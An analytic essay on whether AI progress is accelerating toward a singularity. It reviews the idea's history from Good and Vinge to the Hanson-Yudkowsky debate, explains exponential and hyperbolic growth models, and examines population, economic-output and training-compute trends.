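# Is AI progress accelerating toward a singularity? The historical curve and the case for a takeoff after general intelligence

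## The question, where it comes from, and the terms it uses

A technological singularity, in the loosest sense, is a time when machines improve so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think one is close. They believe AI progress is already accelerating and will turn into a sudden takeoff once machines reach general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work that people can do. Others expect fast progress without a sudden takeoff, and still others expect the current boom to level off.

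Two arguments support the first view, one of which is based on the history of AI. Researchers have worked on AI for seventy years, counting from a summer study group at Dartmouth College in 1956, and for most of that time their programs did little outside narrow tasks. A surprisingly large share of the field's achievements dates from the last few years. A curve of this progress is nearly flat for decades and then rises sharply, which could suggest that it will get even steeper.

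The other argument is about causes and doesn't depend on the historical curve. New knowledge comes from people thinking and running experiments, and only a limited number of people can do this. An AI that could do any intellectual work could do this too, and there could be as many copies of it as there were computers to run them. Some copies would work on AI, so the next AI would arrive sooner and would in turn speed up the development of the one after it.

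People often conflate the argument from the past with the argument from causes, but the two depend on different assumptions. The argument from the past assumes that progress has followed a particular kind of curve and will continue to follow it. The argument from causes can hold even if the curve is ordinary, provided that general AI is possible and that research goes faster when more minds work on it.

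### Models, compute and general intelligence

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by putting enormous quantities of text and other data through it, or by setting it problems and scoring its answers, and adjusting the numbers each time so that it does a little better. Running the finished model takes far less computing power per use than training it, and the developer can run many copies at once. The field calls computing power "compute", and training, running and experimenting all use it. A developer can get a better model by using more compute, or by finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when a new method matches last year's performance with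 half the compute.

In December 2026, the best models can hold a conversation on nearly any subject, write software and do original mathematics. Developers also run them as agents, which take many steps toward a goal and use tools along the way. These agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. But people still set most of the goals and correct a good deal of the work.

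Whether AI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition, and the definitions can put its arrival years apart. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term loosely, for AI that equals or beats human intelligence across a range of tasks. By that standard AGI is already here. A stricter definition requires AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and today's models fall short of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses a strict version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), he expects a machine to pass by 2029. The choice of definition affects the prediction that takeoff follows AGI. Under the loose definition, either a takeoff is under way now or the prediction is in doubt. The argument from causes needs the strict definition,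 under which the prediction has not yet been tested.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes to days, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries.

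### From von Neumann to Christiano

The idea that progress is accelerating toward a singularity is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought, and expected progress to be rising vertically toward infinity by 2025 at the latest.

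The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, in which the world seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. This one-sentence account does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word. Von Neumann's own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, suggests a more practical worry. It argues that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into a limit because it had used up the geographical and political room that once made it safe.

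The British statistician I. J. Good brought intelligent machines into the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The paper became famous for arguing that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good also guessed, with some foresight, that the machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

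"Unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long each step takes. Neither follows from a machine's ability to design a better one. Good's argument also starts with a machine already far beyond any human, so it doesn't cover the progress from human level to that point, which is what people now mean by takeoff. Good's hunch about that period was that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

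Good had offered no arithmetic. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied some. Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on the mathematics of inductive inference since the 1950s, separated a machine with about the problem-solving ability of one person from a set of machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and both of these from machines with many times that community's capacity. To get from the middle stage to the last, Solomonoff wrote down two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start. Let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

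dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation makes the community grow as fast as money can buy new members. The second makes computing get cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it, with A set so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price every four years. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the squared term is what matters. Once c is large, a community twice the size grows about four times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With R = 0.1, enough to buy a tenth of the original community's capacity in a year at starting prices, c reaches infinity in about 11 years.

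Solomonoff did not believe the infinite result, because in science an infinity usually means that the equations stopped being valid somewhere before it. His might fail if computing stopped getting cheaper. It had kept getting cheaper only because a new technology turned up each time, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for technologies nobody had yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He settled on an estimate of hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

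The modern meaning of "singularity" comes largely from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) objected that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than ours essential to the singularity, which he described as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His argument rests mainly on an analogy. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would leave us behind in the same way. The analogy gives no rate, but Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. (Good had thought it more likely than not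 before 2000.) Vinge also described what would happen if the idea was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate increasingly complex design work.

By 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing on a blog over whether an AI would "foom", that is, improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky argued that science and technology have accelerated for thousands of years while the human brain, which does the work, has stayed the same. If progress accelerates even with fixed minds, he reasoned, it should become faster than exponential once an AI can rewrite its own code and so improve the mind doing the work. He also expected this growth to happen in one place, because an improvement to one AI's code would be hard to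 transfer to an AI built differently.

Hanson answered with economic history. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the rate of growth by seemingly similar amounts, and no small group captured most of the gains from farming or industry. Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 they publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that being able to rewrite oneself does not mean knowing how to do it well.

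The Engelbart case is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky's argument was about changing the brain itself, and the mouse did not change its inventors' brains. But Hanson's last remark is valid. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect that the gains would spread through a whole economy of trading partners, with exponential growth like today's but a much shorter doubling time.

Ten years later Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI to do what its developers intend, proposed a way to quantify the disagreement. As AI Impacts quotes him, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a cruder version of a machine is easier to build and so tends to come first, and a crude AGI would already transform the economy.

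A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense can still be very quick. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and that its output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced about one-eightieth of what humans did, so AI alone almost doubled world output over those four years, and ordinary growth makes up the difference. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts. Yet growth due to AI would have been about 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent in successive years, and Bostrom would have called the takeoff moderate. Christiano's test concerns how smooth the growth is, and the essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even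 faster takeoff, actually”* objects to calling this "slow".

Before world output doubled in some number of years, it had usually first doubled over a period four times as long. AI Impacts looked for exceptions and found them only before 3000 BC.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

These writers were not all talking about the same thing. In the strict sense, a singularity is growth that reaches infinity in finite time, as in Solomonoff's equations. In Vinge's sense it is a point beyond which prediction fails. In everyday use it often means no more than very rapid change. (The mathematician's "essential singularity", the term in Ulam's sentence, is closer to Vinge: near such a point a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it behaves wildly and does not simply shoot upward.)

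Suppose someone claims that AI will bring a singularity, and the world economy then starts doubling every month, a figure that came up in the 2008 debate. After a year it would be about 4,000 times its starting size. The claim would be true in the everyday sense of the word. It would be false in the strict sense, because a constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, which does not reach infinity on any date. It might also be false in Vinge's sense, since an economist could still forecast next month's output. Conversely, a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen while every growth rate stayed modest, if one machine much cleverer than its makers made the future impossible for them to predict.

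So evidence for one sense is not always evidence for another. A chart of fast progress directly supports the everyday claim, but it supports the strict claim only if the doubling times keep shrinking in the right way. Vinge's claim is about what people can foresee, which no growth chart measures.

### Who expects what

Belief in a fast takeoff is most common among people who build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and among theorists in Yudkowsky's line. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the idea that automating AI research would have enormous consequences is widespread at the leading developers and almost unheard of in many other circles. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for a "true automated AI researcher". *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes people who build AI and fear that progress will soon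 accelerate violently. The gradual view has supporters among economists who think like Hanson and researchers who think like Christiano, many of whom still expect enormous change. Fisher and Severini describe the sceptics, who expect no takeoff, as an eclectic group with little in common beyond disbelief that AI will live up to such hopes. Occupation is only a rough guide to what someone believes, however. When Toner and colleagues brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters in July 2025, those with strong views were split between expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and expecting slower progress with an early plateau. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible but not on how likely it is. The organisers doubted that new data would be enough to settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how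 AI research works.

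## The argument from a steep recent rise, and the curve it needs

The argument from the past has five premises:

1. AI research began in the 1950s.
2. Most of what it has achieved falls in the last few years.
3. The rise has a lasting cause, so it will continue.
4. General intelligence will arrive while it continues.
5. General intelligence will make it steeper.

If all five are true, a takeoff follows AGI. The fifth belongs to the argument from causes. Without it, a steep curve leads to AGI and then continues as before, which would be remarkable but not a takeoff.

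The best-known version of this reasoning is the "law of accelerating returns" that Ray Kurzweil proposed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by which technology, like biological evolution, progresses exponentially. On Kurzweil's figures, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the whole twentieth century achieved only as much as twenty years at the pace of 2000, while the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000 years' worth. Kurzweil thought most forecasters missed this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they expect about as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty. On this account, they are surprised at the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive.

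Twenty years later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the same curve. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that technological progress is a smooth exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". But if the curve always looks vertical ahead, the fact that it looks vertical now is no sign that a takeoff has started. Altman's better argument is the one from causes, that researchers already use AI to build better AI.

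Kurzweil's charts go back to the beginning of life, and Altman was writing about technology in general. The seventy-year picture of AI applies their reasoning to a single field.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let A be the quantity that is growing, whatever it measures. One equation covers three of the shapes that people have in mind:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which A grows, and k is a positive constant. The number e (not the base of natural logarithms) sets how strongly the size of A affects its own growth. If e is −1, A rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If e is 0, A rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k. If e is above 0, the percentage rises as A gets bigger.

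To solve the equation when e is not 0, put everything containing A on one side, so that A^(−1−e) dA = k dt, and integrate from a starting value A₀ at time 0:

A^(−e) = A₀^(−e) − e·k·t

A = (A₀^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e)

With a positive e, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite time, when A becomes infinite:

t* = A₀^(−e) / (e·k) = 1 / (e·g₀)

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate. Something that starts out growing at 2 per cent a year therefore becomes infinite after 50 years if e = 1, and after 500 years if e = 0.1. Any positive e, however small, gives a finite date. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, though strictly the curve is a hyperbola only when e = 1.

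Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, which corresponds to an e of about 0.15. The doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on, and infinitely many of them would take 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months in total. A would be about a thousand times its starting size after 46 months and about a million times after 62. The 52nd doubling would take less than a day. If the doubling time stayed at 7 months instead, A would grow only about a thousandfold in 70 months. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first, because the second doubling ends after 13.3 months on the hyperbolic curve and after 14 on the exponential one.

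Doubling times can also shrink toward zero without producing a singularity at any finite date. If they run 7 months, then 7/2, 7/3, 7/4 and so on, their sum has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. But A would still double more than 12,000 times in the first 70 months, which is so fast that its remaining finite would make no practical difference. Whether growth meets the strict definition of a singularity therefore matters less in practice than whether doubling times are shrinking and how long they can keep shrinking.

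Kurzweil's argument is the most famous one for a singularity, but it doesn't predict a singularity in the strict sense, where growth becomes infinite at a finite date. His main claim doesn't require doubling times to shrink, because if the rate of progress doubles every decade, so does the accumulated total, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil did think some technologies, such as computing, had grown faster than this, with a growth rate that itself rises exponentially, but that still gives no finite date. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that "singularity" referred to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to infinity.

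In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, as hyperbolic growth requires. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the human population had done so, with its growth rate rising from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and finally 1 per cent. Christiano was right about the history, but that trend later ended, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating a similar one.

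### Why the last few years always look steep

Suppose AI has progressed exponentially since 1956 with a doubling time of 5 years. Ten years ago it stood at a quarter of its present level, so three-quarters of the entire rise has happened since. For a doubling time of T years, the share of the rise that falls in the last ten years is close to

1 − 2^(−10/T)

which gives 75 per cent for 5 years and 97 per cent for 2 years. Anyone who plots the whole seventy years sees a long flat stretch and then a cliff.

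A chart drawn at an earlier date would have shown a similar cliff. With the same 5-year doubling time, the decade before 2006 would have accounted for 75 per cent of the rise up to then. The decade before 1986 would have accounted for 76 per cent, slightly more because the record was shorter. People at either date could have announced that a takeoff was beginning, but they would have been wrong, because the doubling time in this example never changes.

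If most of AI's achievements came in the last ten of its seventy years, progress has not been linear, because linear progress would put only 14 per cent of them in that decade. But an exponential, a hyperbola and the early part of a curve that is about to level off would all fit this pattern.

Kevin Kelly made this complaint about Kurzweil's charts in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same at every point but replied that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later, the network changed the world when it grew by the same factor, from 10 million machines to 80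 million.

This is a good reply, but it depends on how large a quantity is relative to something else, not on the shape of the curve. Eighty million machines mattered because that was a lot compared with the number of people who might use them. Similarly, in Kurzweil's parable, lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The outcome depends on the size of the lake, which also limits the growth. For AI, the natural comparison is with the work that people do, and a model can reach that level through ordinary exponential growth.

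### Capability has no natural unit

*Halfway to the Singularity* plots the number of internet hosts on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. On the linear scale, the number seems to explode from nowhere around 1993. The logarithmic scale, on which each equal step is a tenfold increase, shows a nearly constant growth rate, and the only surprise is a slight slowdown in 1986. Both charts plot the same countable quantity, and a reader can check its doubling time on either.

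No such check exists for AI capability, because it has no agreed unit. Researchers measure it by test scores, ratings or the length of the tasks a model can complete, and any of these can serve as the vertical axis. If a score rises by one point a year, then capability defined as 2 raised to the power of that score doubles every year. A change of scale can also straighten a hyperbola. If A is heading for infinity with e = 1, then −1/A rises in a straight line and reaches only zero on the date when A becomes infinite.

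In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) base a forecast of AI capability on task length, measured in human working time. The length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time has doubled about every 7 months. Counting each doubling of task length as a doubling of capability, they conclude that AI is becoming more than three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. By 2030, they forecast, it will be about 5,000 times as capable as OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, and 200 times as capable as its 2025 model, GPT-5.

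The arithmetic is right, since six years contain just over ten doublings. But the trend is in task length, and "times as capable" treats length as capability. A thousand working hours is about six months. An engineer who can carry out a six-month project is much more useful than one who can manage only an hour's job, but few people would call the first a thousand times as capable. The two forecasts for 2030 imply that GPT-5 was 25 times as capable as GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a test of ten kinds of mental ability on which GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. By that measure GPT-5 is about twice as capable, though the score can't show explosive growth because its maximum is 100.

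Neither figure is wrong. People can at least check a forecast made in hours of work, and a model that could reliably do six-month projects would transform many businesses, whatever we called it. But the shape of the curve depends on the unit, so it is a mistake to treat that shape as a fact about intelligence.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Population has a natural unit, which makes it a fairer test of extrapolation. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted the growth equation above to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

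They had a reason to expect a positive e. Animals that only compete do worse as they crowd together, but people can communicate, cooperate and copy one another's inventions, so a bigger population might grow faster. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that e is practically 1 too, which means that the growth rate doubled whenever the population did. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, over two thousand years that included the Black Death and the industrial revolution. The three researchers worked out that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

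The exact day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that it was von Foerster's birthday. But the population kept up with the curve for a generation. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date, according to *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* by Brad Willms.

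By then the growth rate had been falling for decades. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that it peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (Nielsen, 2018) puts the start of the slowdown at about 1963. On von Foerster's formula, the growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, so from about 1980 matching it required faster growth than humanity had ever achieved. The population stayed above the formula's projection for some years after that only because it had built up a lead. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the slowdown very late.

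Population growth slowed because people in most of the world became richer and had fewer children over the last century or so, not because of famine or a shortage of space. For most of history, better farming had produced more food, more food had allowed more people to survive, and more people had produced more ideas about farming. This loop broke when extra output no longer turned into extra people. There was no sign of this change in the 24 estimates. The formula gives about 54 billion people for the middle of 2023, when there were 8 billion, and the Friday it predicted has now passed.

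Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the fast hyperbola fits only the years from 1700 to 2000. That curve extrapolates to infinity in 2030. Until 1700 the population had followed a slower curve that extrapolates to infinity in about 3130. Even with perfect data and mathematics, an extrapolation made in 1700 would therefore have been wrong by eleven centuries, because the industrial revolution was about to begin. Yakovenko now expects the population to peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion, which is also an extrapolation. Even a good fit does not fix the date precisely. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and found that all three fit with small changes in the exponent, from 0.88 to 1.14. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*,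 still wondered in a parenthesis whether the 1970 peak in the growth rate was only "preliminary".

### World output and the year 2047

Even if extra output no longer leads to population growth, it might still lead to new ideas, so output is a better quantity to track than population. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tracked it over 12,000 years. The estimates begin in 10,000 BC, when perhaps 4 million people each produced about $400 worth of goods a year, and end in 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion.

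*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical version of this work, adds random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention alters all later growth. The best estimate of e is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is well above zero. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped the shocks would make infinite output avoidable, but the probability of avoiding it in the model is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

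Output might grow like this because an economy can invest what it produces in both its inputs and its technology. If it doubles its workers, machines and skills, it can produce twice as much. If it also doubles its technology, output doubles again, because everyone can use a new idea at once. Roodman's example starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and an output of 1. When each input has doubled, output is 4. Investing that output adds four units to each input, which takes them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Economists' standard models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however many resources society puts into research. Roodman found acceleration easier to explain than the steady growth of the past two centuries. American income per person, for example, has risen by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

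This gives the hyperbola a mechanism, but it does not make 2047 a good forecast. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking its prediction of the next figure. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four figures since 1990 came out low. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered at random, but they come in runs. By the formula for t*, with an e of 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires output to have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only about 3.7 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, the formula gives a date in the late 2060s. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure also assumes that the model is correct, as Roodman says plainly.

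Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, read the same long record differently, fitting a separate exponential to each of the three eras that later came up in the debate with Yudkowsky. On this view, a jump to a faster growth rate is hard to predict from earlier data. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* rejected the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (e = 1). Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that e need not equal 1, since any e above 0 gives a finite date. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but that does not settle whether history was one smooth curve or a few jumps.

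Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thought AI was the most likely cause of another explosion. The instability can also lead to decline. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output shot upward and then collapsed. Roodman's work supports the argument about AI by showing that growth has accelerated over thousands of years, for reasons economists can explain. But output has fallen behind the curve since 1990, so anyone who predicts a takeoff from this record is predicting a return to the old trend.

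### S-curves, and whether new ones follow

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who had studied accelerating change before reading Kurzweil, thinks such curves always bend. Modis attacked Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and later reduced the case to one principle. According to Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, every exponential in a real growth process is the beginning of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual equation for one is

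dA/dt = r·A·(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential at the rate r. As A approaches K, growth stops.

If Kurzweil's "knee" is the point where an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential, it comes at about 13 per cent of the curve's ceiling at the latest. Modis therefore estimates in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that only about a factor of ten of growth remains.

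I doubt this step, because Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" is only where growth becomes noticeable, and that depends on the scale of the chart.

An S-curve that has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling is 13 per cent below the exponential it started on, and one that has reached 1 per cent is only 1 per cent below. If nobody can yet see growth falling short of the exponential, the ceiling could be ten times the present level or ten thousand times. Modis's principle is sound, since nothing physical grows exponentially for ever, but we can't tell from it when the growth will end.

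In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tests an exponential trend in the major milestones of cosmic and human history against an S-curve. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis finds that none appeared. The S-curve puts the next one around 2033. The test depends on a judgment about what counts as a milestone. If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 counts, it came too late for the exponential and too early for the S-curve.

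Kurzweil had already answered the general objection in *One Half an Argument*, which accepts that each particular technology follows an S-curve but describes the history of computing as a "cascade" of them, in which a new technology takes over as the old one reaches its limit. If each technology has ten times the ceiling of the one before and arrives ten years after it, the whole series grows exponentially, doubling every 3 years. If the next technology is late, growth levels off until it arrives.

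The reply therefore depends on a supply of new technologies, as Solomonoff had seen in 1985. Kurzweil told Kelly that anyone who extends an exponential has to make sure the technologies to support it are available and will not run out. So far they have arrived more slowly than Kurzweil expected. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares his 2005 forecast for computing power per thousand dollars with his own later data and finds that the 2023 figure was about a hundredth of the forecast. American productivity, which reflects technology of every kind, rose by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. AI still advanced quickly, so cheaper computing can't fully explain its rise.

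### What the argument still needs

To argue from a steep chart to a takeoff, a proponent first needs a measure that means something outside the chart, such as hours of skilled work or the cost of a finished job. The doubling time on that measure then has to keep shrinking long enough for the trend to be distinguishable from noise. In the 7-month example, the fifth doubling takes 4.6 months. If the measurement error is too large to distinguish 4.6 months from 7, nobody can tell whether the curve is a hyperbola or an exponential, even after more than thirtyfold progress.

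A faster trend would still need a lasting cause. A developer who doubles spending every year will get a steep curve until the money runs out, and a single good invention can shorten the doubling time once without shortening it again. Hyperbolic growth requires a loop in which better AI leads to faster improvement, and the history of population growth shows that such a loop can stop when one part of it fails. The curve also has to lead to AGI, and rising scores on tasks that are easy to grade don't show that it will.

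AGI in the strict sense has never existed, so no historical curve can show that it would speed up progress. The nearest evidence is the effect of today's AI on its own development.

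## What seventy years of AI research look like when measured

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped to make a significant advance in one summer. Over the next three decades, funders gave up on the field twice. A chart that is flat from 1956 to 2012 shows neither those collapses nor the good deal of progress made in that period.

### From Dartmouth to reasoning models

The first AI programs did things that people find difficult. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems in symbolic logic, and in the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA simulated conversation by turning the user's words into questions. These programs impressed Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, who said in 1970 that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away, according to a University of Miami timeline.

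Things that people find easy turned out to be harder. In 1966, according to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025), Minsky gave a first-year undergraduate one summer to make a computer describe the scene in front of a television camera. It took about half a century for programs to reliably name the main object in a photograph. The logic programs also did badly on larger problems, because the number of possibilities to search exploded. Britain cut its funding in 1973, American funders followed, and the first "AI winter" lasted for the rest of the decade.

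The field recovered with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules gathered from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing infections or working out which parts a computer order needed. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build machines that would reason and converse. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and useless outside their specialty, and by the late 1980s the market for them had collapsed and much of the funding had disappeared.

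Specialised programs kept improving. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which used 256 chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov (Internet Chess Club, 2025). An upgraded version beat him the next year. Deep Blue could only play chess, although many people had assumed that champion-level chess would take something like general intelligence.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that in that year's ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, a network called AlexNet got 16.4 per cent wrong, while every other team got at least 25 per cent wrong. New promises followed, including one by the carmaker Nissan in 2013 to sell self-driving cars by 2020, which it did not keep.

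Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text. This network design directly relates each word in a passage to the others, and it suits training on many chips at once. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer trained only to predict the next piece of text, could also summarise and translate (World Economic Forum, 2024). In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI has promised an automated researcher by March 2028.

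AI researchers have both overestimated and underestimated what would come next. Minsky promised far too much in 1970, while "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a way to improve translation, and it became the basis of nearly every leading model since.

### Training compute since 1952

Training compute is the longest data series that covers the field as a whole. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it took to train each of 123 milestone systems. Between 1952 and 2010, the trend rose from about 30,000 operations to about 200 trillion, doubling every 21 months. Chips improved at nearly the same rate, so this growth required only a small rise in spending.

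Around 2010 the doubling time for training compute fell to 5.7 months. From late 2015 large companies trained a few models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models. Compute for these larger models seemed to double more slowly, about every 10 months, but that estimate rests on only 16 models.

Growth has continued at about the faster pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, finds that training compute for notable models has grown between 4.4-fold and 4.7-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. Some of Epoch AI's estimates for single systems are:

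| System | Date | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

xAI's Grok 4 used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet. If compute had kept doubling every 21 months after AlexNet, it would have reached about 150 times AlexNet's level by mid-2025, or 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is between the amounts used for GPT-1 and BERT, two 2018 language models that could not hold a useful conversation.

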